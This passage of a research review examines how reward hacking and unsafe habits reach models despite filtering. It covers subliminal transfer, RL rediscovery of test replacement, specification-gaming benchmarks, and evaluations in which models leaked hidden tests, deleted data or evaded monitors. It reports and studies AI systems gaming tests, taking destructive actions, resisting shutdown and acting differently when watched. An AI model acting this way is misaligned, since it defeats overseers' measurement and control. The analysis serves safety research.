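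Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) independently reproduced the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told each teacher to love a particular animal, actor or politician, collected 30,000 continuations of number sequences, filtered them and trained a student on 10,000 of those left. A control student learned from a teacher with no such instruction. In the most extreme case, with Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher was told to love Trump named him in about 78%.

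The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell one animal-loving teacher's numbers from the control teacher's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A stronger classifier might do better, but this result is discouraging for any filter that judges examples by their content. Shortening the numbers from three digits to one made the transfer stronger, though the researchers had expected it to leave less room for a hidden signal.

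The effect is uneven, however. Some students became less likely to name their teacher's animal, and sequences of chess moves passed on preferences more weakly than numbers did. Mistral's Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait or task. In the original work, too, transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning also depends on LoRA, a common training shortcut that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also usually faded when the prompt changed. One Qwen student whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the training system prompt, but in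 only 13% with an empty one, close to its 9% before training.

This is reassuring for developers who train every parameter, as in pretraining. But anyone who tests a student under one prompt and deploys it under another could miss the trait entirely. A test could also miss a trait by looking only for the teacher's, since a student may pick up a related one instead, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

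*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* studies a trait closer to exploits than a favorite animal is, because the trait is a way of acting. The researchers trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to delete files and accounts when milder options were available, then had it plan routine tasks such as writing reports. They removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns such as "purg" and "wipe". Students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

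Some of that increase did not come from the teacher's habit. Students of a control teacher, trained on the same tasks in the same format but with reversible actions, chose destruction first 6.9% of the time. The training plans were short and committed to one action immediately, which was enough to make the students quicker to act. When the agents could investigate before acting, the control students' rate was 4.9%, near the original model's 3.2%, while the biased students' rate stayed at 24.9%, which is the 20-point gap mentioned above.

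A second filter didn't help. The researchers had another language model read the surviving plans for any hint of destruction, and it removed one of 1,200. The students' average rate was 35.5% before this filter and 41.8% after it, but the difference means little because results varied widely between runs (8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% in the main setting).

The researchers could not find what transmitted the habit. The filter may be partly responsible. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the students might have picked up the habit from which tasks remained. This is the earlier objection about skewed data, and if it is right, checking examples one at a time can't solve the problem. But transfer persisted with larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans, so heavy filtering isn't necessary for transfer.

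Changing the model family weakened the effect but did not clearly remove it. Qwen students of the Llama teacher chose destruction first in 25.5% of tasks, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model. In one of the three runs, however, the rate fell to 3.6%, well below the original model's. Nief and colleagues found no transfer of preferences in Llama 3.1, so agent plans may transfer more than number sequences do.

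A developer who knew how the teacher represented the trait internally could perhaps block its transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the transfer to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. Adding that direction to a model while it generated numbers was enough to pass on a love of cats, which the student expressed about 20 times as often as the original model. Removing the direction prevented the transfer. But the developer would have to know which trait to look for, and filters already fail on exploits that nobody has recognized.

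### Mild exploits left in the data

Developers might also leave in some exploits on purpose because they seem harmless, such as an email that repeats a polite phrase to satisfy a word count. Removing only the serious cases also means fewer false positives.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn from such examples. They had GPT-4o write 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of low-stakes task, such as writing a poem or a simple function. In each, the user explains how they will score the answer, and the assistant gives a poor answer that scores well. They also used GPT-4o to remove dialogues in which the assistant was dishonest or gave harmful advice. They then fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, on the dialogues.

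The trained models exploited scoring rules they had never seen. Given a choice of graders, they preferred those likely to overlook a bad answer, and when asked to write a reward function, they wrote one that returned the maximum score. GPT-4.1 tried to cheat in 94% of chess games played through a command line, even when nothing in the prompt suggested it, but it was not good at cheating. When the researchers explicitly told models to cheat, training on the dialogues lowered their success rate at cheating from 27% to 8%, possibly because every training example was a single exchange and the chess hack took several steps.

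GPT-4.1 also became misaligned in other ways, such as trying to copy its own weights to avoid being shut down, although it gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice. Training on the coding examples alone did not cause this misalignment. Both cheating and misalignment still spread when Taylor and colleagues heavily diluted the dialogues with ordinary ones, so a developer can't rely on clean data to cancel the effect of a small number of mild exploits.

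The online post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning models on exploits that caused minor harm raised their rate of successful exploits from 28% to 78% on tasks where cheating caused serious harm. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight also made models more likely to evade oversight in order to cheat (from 23% to 50%). All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the behavior spread.

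These results complicate the earlier advice to filter severe exploits first. In that example, removing only the severe exploits, which each cause a hidden loss of 100 units, cut the average hidden loss k from 0.119 to 0.019. If training on the minor ones led the model to produce severe ones in just 0.05% of outputs, k would rise to 0.069, erasing half of the benefit. Severe exploits are still the right ones to remove first, but the developer can't assume that their rate stays at zero while milder ones remain.

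### Rediscovery during reinforcement learning

A model can also find an exploit for itself. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B with RL on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. They told the model in each prompt that a function called run_tests would check its solution, but not that it could replace this function by defining its own with the same name. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of its answers.

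In every run, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, the models cheated in 79% of their answers to new problems, even though the researchers had renamed the testing function to make sure the models hadn't just memorized it. In another 14% of answers, the model solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. Models trained without the loophole almost never cheated.

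Even at a starting rate of 0.09%, RL gives a model many chances to produce exploits. If each step used 256 answers, as the batch size suggests, then 100 steps at that rate would include about 23 exploits or attempts, and each success would get the same reward as a correct solution. To expect only one in a full run of 200 steps, a developer would have to cut the starting rate about 46-fold, to 0.002%. Filtering the training data might do that for a trick that needs obscure knowledge, but it seems unlikely to work here, because any competent Python programmer knows how to define a function.

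Wong and colleagues also filtered during RL. A monitor flagged exploits, and training either ignored the flagged answers (screening) or reduced their reward (a penalty). Both methods worked well with a perfect monitor, and the resulting models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. But screening still left an exploit rate of 0.9%, which was ten times the starting rate and slowly climbing, while the penalty kept the rate near zero.

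This happened because the monitor flagged an answer only if the program was wrong and passed its own fake tests. Answers that solved the problem but also replaced the tests were not flagged and earned reward. Training therefore kept rewarding test replacement, just as training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers had rewarded thinking about special cases.

With imperfect monitors, cheating in most runs either didn't take hold or rose to between 40% and 60%. A Claude judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of the exploits during training, but it also flagged so many honest answers that its overall accuracy was about 50%. Cheating broke out in two of the three runs that used it for screening. Wong and colleagues saw one reason for such failures in a run with a different monitor. Once screening had removed more than half of the answers, the few exploits that slipped through had a large influence on each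 update because honest solutions to hard problems were rare.

A monitor's accuracy did not reliably predict whether cheating would break out. A small classifier that read the model's internal activity was 80% accurate during training and, with a penalty, reduced the exploit rate to zero. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, also with a penalty, left an average exploit rate of 15% because cheating broke out in one of its three runs. These comparisons are rough because each setting had only three runs. In the runs that ended in cheating, monitors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy over training, which may mean that the models were learning to evade them.

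*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that could rewrite their tests during RL. In roughly the first ten steps they often tried this, but their own programs failed the new tests. They then stopped trying and worked on the problems honestly. After about step 25, having earned little reward that way, they went back to rewriting tests and this time succeeded. A developer who sampled answers at step 15 could have concluded that the exploit had disappeared.

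IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* (2026) reports similar results on other kinds of task, using four training environments with deliberate flaws. In one, models graded their own answers and faced only occasional audits, and they learned to claim they were always right. In another, they could write directly to the field that held their score. A third rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, and the fourth gave models a stylistic cue that indicated whether they were being tested. Exploits appeared in nearly every case without instructions to cheat. Some models came across an exploit by chance and RL amplified it, while the word-overlap reward favored bad summaries from the start. Models that had learned one exploit often found others faster, and models trained on a cheating model's answers cheated more.

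### Why clean demonstrations worked in Countdown

These results seem to conflict with *Countdown-Code*, where removing about 190 exploits from 15,599 demonstrations kept cheating near zero through a full round of RL on a flawed reward. The experiments differ in where the data came from, what the filter checked, and what happened to the model afterward.

| Experiment | Source of the examples | What the filter removed | Training after filtering | Result |
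|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Countdown-Code*, clean data | o4-mini, with no request to cheat | Answers that passed without solving the puzzle | SFT, then RL | Exploits near zero |
| Honest answers from GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, told to pass at any cost | Special-cased programs | SFT without the instruction | Exploits rose |
| *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* | A model trained to delete things | Plans that mentioned deletion | SFT | Deletion first in 35.5% of tasks |
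| *School of Reward Hacks* | GPT-4o, writing mild exploits | Dishonest or harmful answers | SFT | Cheating spread to new tasks |
| *Steering RL Training*, screening | The model itself, during RL | Wrong programs that passed fake tests | RL, with screening at every step | Exploits at 0.9% |

In Countdown, the teacher had no apparent general tendency to cheat. The answers left after filtering were probably ordinary arithmetic, with little talk of getting around the test. The researchers used the same prompt to collect the answers and train on them. The teacher was an OpenAI model and the student a Qwen model, which makes subliminal transfer less likely.

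The way a teacher produces its answers can matter even when nobody deliberately put exploits in them. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained models on science questions with a reward based on a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. One model began with SFT on answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the rubric. After 600 steps of RL, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for language such as claims to have met the requirements. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims, its overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another model began with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's predictions about them. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and its score barely changed.

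The Countdown filter also used the true score, so it removed every exploit of the kind the researchers were counting. Like the screening in *Steering RL Training*, it would have failed to remove an answer that solved the puzzle and also rewrote the test. This probably did no harm, because o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so few answers would have done both.

The amount of RL does not explain the difference by itself. The Countdown run was longer, with about 160,000 answers against roughly 51,000 in the LeetCode runs, although its learning rate was more than 20 times lower, so each step changed the model less. RL in the Countdown run was still strong enough to turn 1.2% contamination into cheating on nearly every puzzle. Whether the model ever tried the exploit, and how much reward it gained by doing so, seems to have mattered more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to cheat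 from RL alone, and it could solve most of the puzzles honestly, so an exploit offered little extra reward. Qwen3-4B seldom solved the hard problems it was given, which made a rare exploit very valuable.

Clean demonstrations therefore protected a model that was unlikely to discover the exploit on its own, on a task it could mostly do. The researchers didn't test these demonstrations on the two models that had learned to cheat from RL alone.

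### Which routes reach a quantilizer

A quantilizer doesn't retrain on the proxy score, so it avoids most of the rise in exploits that RL caused in Qwen3-4B. If the untrained model is the base distribution, its 0.09% rate of exploits and attempted exploits gives a worst case of 0.9% at q = 0.1 and 9% at q = 0.01, compared with 79% after RL. Best-of-100 sampling has an 8.6% chance of drawing at least one exploit or attempt. On a problem the model almost never solves, it would often return that draw, but the rate could not keep climbing as it does in RL.

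The protection is lost if RL produced the base distribution, as it did for most current commercial models. If a developer applied a quantilizer with q = 0.01 to the model that Wong and colleagues screened, the base exploit rate would be 0.9% and the worst case would be 90%. That guarantee is almost useless, even though the monitor was perfect by its own definition.

The other routes don't depend on RL, and all of them raise ε before the quantilizer selects anything. The data in the deletion experiment contained no destructive actions, so a developer who estimated the exploit rate from the data would put it near zero. Even when the students could investigate first, they began with a destructive action 24.9% of the time. If that were an exploit rate, the quantilizer would provide no guarantee at any q below about 0.25. The error is much larger than the theorem about unprecedented events would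 predict for an ideal imitator, and it appears on fairly ordinary tasks.

A base distribution's exposure to these routes depends mostly on who wrote its training data. A model pretrained on human text has no teacher model with a similar network, so subliminal transfer should be a minor concern, although web text now includes a good deal of model output. Mild exploits are common in human code and would be hard to remove. A model fine-tuned on another model's answers is exposed to all of these routes, particularly if the developer prompted the teacher differently from the student.

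This is a problem for the proposal to train a student on a quantilizer's selected outputs, which would avoid drawing 100 samples per answer. Subliminal learning works best when the student starts as a copy of the same base model, as it normally would here. Filtering the selected outputs between rounds would catch visible exploits but might not remove the habits that produce them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits through successive generations of models, each trained on the filtered outputs of the one before. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones.

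The same mechanisms might help a developer who starts with a trustworthy teacher. In the deletion experiment, the researchers also trained a teacher to prefer reversible actions. Its students chose the reversible option in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. They may have learned this by ordinary imitation, because the filter removed only destructive plans and left the reversible ones. Deletion was also the correct action in the test tasks, so the students had become too cautious.

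## What is observed in widely used models

Anyone who can't afford to pretrain a model must start from someone else's base distribution, usually a released model that has already been through RL. Outside testers and developers have both published figures on how often such models cheat. These figures give a rough starting value for ε but are much weaker evidence about whether curation lowers it.

### Eight settings that invite exploits

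Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers and users didn't want.

| Setting | What counts as an exploit |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Giving the rating link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article when the file is empty |
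| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant, more often than one that recommends a new Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Programming, easy problems | Passing every test when one of them is wrong |
| Programming, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt marks as high-scoring |
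| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that the prompt links to high reward |

Every leading model in the tests used exploits at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. The settings make cheating tempting, so the rates probably overstate how often these models cheat in ordinary work.

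The exploit in the customer service setting would be hard to filter out. A single conversation without a rating link looks like an oversight, and the bias appears only when many conversations are compared, so a filter that checks examples one at a time would keep them all.

The most informative comparison used four pairs of open-weight models, where the second model in each pair was made by training the first further, including with RL on reasoning tasks. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding settings. A 301% increase roughly quadruples the rate, so a quantilizer would have to keep four times as many outputs for the same worst-case exploit rate.

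Some of this rise reflects greater ability, because the earlier models had trouble with the more complicated tasks, such as data entry, and sometimes never reached the point where they could cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether RL had rewarded exploits directly or had taught a style of reasoning that leads to them.

More reasoning raised exploit rates slightly. All six models that the researchers tested at two levels of reasoning effort used exploits more often at the higher level, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. Unusually, the two Claude models had rates at or near their highest with reasoning off.

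Letting a model decline an impossible task greatly reduced exploit rates for OpenAI's and xAI's models but left the other models' rates unchanged or slightly higher. In data entry, this option brought the rate below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which was at 7%. An instruction that named and forbade the exploit nearly eliminated it in the sales setting but made only a modest difference in programming.

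### When cheating decides the measurement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, could not reliably measure the ability of a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated so often. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR got three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026).

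| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR did not publish the rate and thinks the wording of the prompts can affect it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed the post, but METR reports that it did not change any conclusions because of their review.

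The middle row matters most for a quantilizer. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several long tasks, meaning it had flagged every attempt at them. A quantilizer choosing among those attempts could only have returned a cheating one, whatever its q.

### Rates in late 2026

Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, began publishing cheating rates for many models in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The definition of cheating is broad. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

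The rates below for the GPT-6.2 models and the two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The other rates come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a news report on the same results. In the last column, each run counts as one draw from the base distribution.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Worst case at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
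| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | 100% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | 100% |

Even the best of these models has a worst case of 80% at q = 0.01. iAfrica reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants to build a quantilizer, because open-weight models are the easiest to retrain and to sample from in large numbers.

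The ranking of models depends on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark. Neither result is wrong, since the tests use different mixes of tasks, but neither can be taken as the exploit rate on a developer's own tasks.

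Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated system without leaving a defined area. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat some of the time. During one test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI found no clear relation between cheating and capability, and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more.

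These rates are lower bounds, because AISI counted only the cheating its automated monitor found. The models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a developer who filters demonstrations by searching the reasoning for signs of cheating would miss many exploits. When asked afterward, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### What developers report

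Anthropic has reported its own tests of several Claude models on tasks with no honest solution. The figures below come from two secondary accounts, an online summary titled *Reward Hacking* and a review by All Things How.

| Model | Impossible tasks | Cheating, ordinary prompt | Cheating, prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Coding | 45% | 12.5% |
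| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer's graphical interface | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Using a computer's graphical interface | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Opus 4.7 responded much better to the instruction than Opus 4.6 did, but the two models behaved the same without it. On the interface tasks, the instruction made Opus 4.6 cheat more often. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6, the document describing the model's tests and risks.

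None of these figures compares curated with uncurated data. The 0.09% exploit rate in the *Occamy-1.0* audit is far below any rate in Gray Swan's table, but it comes from the developers' own tasks, under safeguards that block many exploits, so the difference should not be attributed to data curation.

### Why these comparisons can't isolate curation

Two successive models from one company usually differ in their pretraining text, demonstrations, RL tasks, graders and size. A change in any of these could alter the exploit rate.

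Greater ability alone can greatly lower a model's exploit rate. Suppose a model can't solve 40% of its tasks honestly and cheats on a quarter of those, so its exploit rate is 10%. Its successor can't solve 10% of them and also cheats on a quarter, so its rate is 2.5%. The rate has fallen fourfold, though neither the data nor the model's behavior when stuck has changed, and a quantilizer would be no safer on the tasks that remain hard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) claims that Opus 5.5 improves on Opus 5 in coding, computer use and long professional tasks, so any comparison of their exploit rates would be confounded by ability.

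Comparisons between companies are even weaker evidence of how a model was trained. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's own explanation that Claude Sonnet 3.7 special-cased tests partly because its RL training had rewarded special-casing. Yet that model was among the least likely to cheat in their eight settings. Someone who knew only its low average rate might have inferred that Anthropic had kept exploits out of its training.

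A low measured rate can also mean that a model behaves differently when tested. peralice added one line to the start of a prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. But a developer who had measured only the 7% rate would have calculated a worst case of 70% at q = 0.1, when the 34% rate allowed no guarantee.

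METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because it was easy to see. It would become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehavior, since they might have learned to evade detection. On Gray Swan's test five months later, GPT-6.2 Sol had one of the lowest rates of any model. The tests are too different to show a decline or its cause.

To measure the effect of curation alone, a developer would have to train two copies of a model the same way, except for filtering one copy's data, and test both on equally difficult tasks. *Countdown-Code* did this for demonstrations. No company appears to have published such a comparison for a widely used model.

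### Cheating AIs in the training text

Pretraining text from before about 2023 contains little about language models cheating on tests. Newer text includes system cards, research papers and user complaints that describe it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An automated classifier labeled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. These counts don't give an exploit rate, because the number of uneventful sessions is unknown. They do show that pretraining data collected today can include many accounts of AI agents cheating.

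Some forum users have suggested that web accounts of reward hacking make newer models more likely to start out as reward hackers. In the closest test, an experiment by Hu and colleagues, documents about a reward-hacking Claude made hacking more common, but most of the effect disappeared after realistic later training. Scattered accounts on the web would probably have a smaller effect.

Researchers used RL to train GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on coding environments with many different flaws, without describing the hacks to them. Both models found exploits fairly easily, whereas Anthropic had to supply documents before its model in the MacDiarmid study learned the hacks. The difference might come from recent pretraining text or from the RL that both open-weight models had already been through.

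These two models came to cheat often without becoming misaligned in other ways. One commenter suggested that the new text might also explain this, because a model that starts to hack can now imitate a familiar character, the coding agent that cheats but isn't malicious. The commenter thought this was unlikely for GPT-OSS but possible for Kimi. If so, the text makes exploits less harmful but perhaps more common, much as inoculation does.

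Code written by AI agents may matter more than stories about them. Suppose human programmers use exploits in 0.1% of programs and agents in 2%. If agents write a tenth of the code in a new training set, its exploit rate is 0.29%, nearly three times the human rate. A developer could avoid this by pretraining only on text from before agents were common, but the model would know less about newer software. Training matched models on text up to different dates would also directly test the hypothesis.

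### A reference model that moves

Later training can move a model away from human text even when each stage limits how far the model may move. If the developer uses the result of each stage as the reference model for the next stage's KL penalty, the limit resets every time.

Suppose a pretrained model produces an exploit in 0.01% of its answers, and each stage may diverge from its own reference by at most 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits). The table shows the highest exploit rate an optimizer could reach by using all of the permitted divergence to make exploits more common.

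| After stage | Highest possible exploit rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 4 | 49% |
| 5 | 71% |

With a fixed reference, the same total of 0.5 nats would allow a rate of only 8.6%. After the fifth stage, the model is about 6 nats from the pretrained model, twelve times the sum of the five allowances. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. The divergence reported at each stage would be small, and only a comparison with the pretrained model would reveal the drift.

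The calculation is a worst case, and real training may move much less. But the reference can also move without any KL penalty, through the demonstrations. In one of the four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, the earlier model was a version of OLMo 3 from before its RL. Its developers had already fine-tuned it on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two models that had been through RL and had higher exploit rates than the models they came from. Further training that included RL raised OLMo's exploit rate by 32%, the smallest increase of the four, which the researchers attribute to this earlier fine-tuning. A developer who chose the earlier OLMo as her base distribution because it had not yet been through RL would still have inherited some of the behavior that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 learned in RL.
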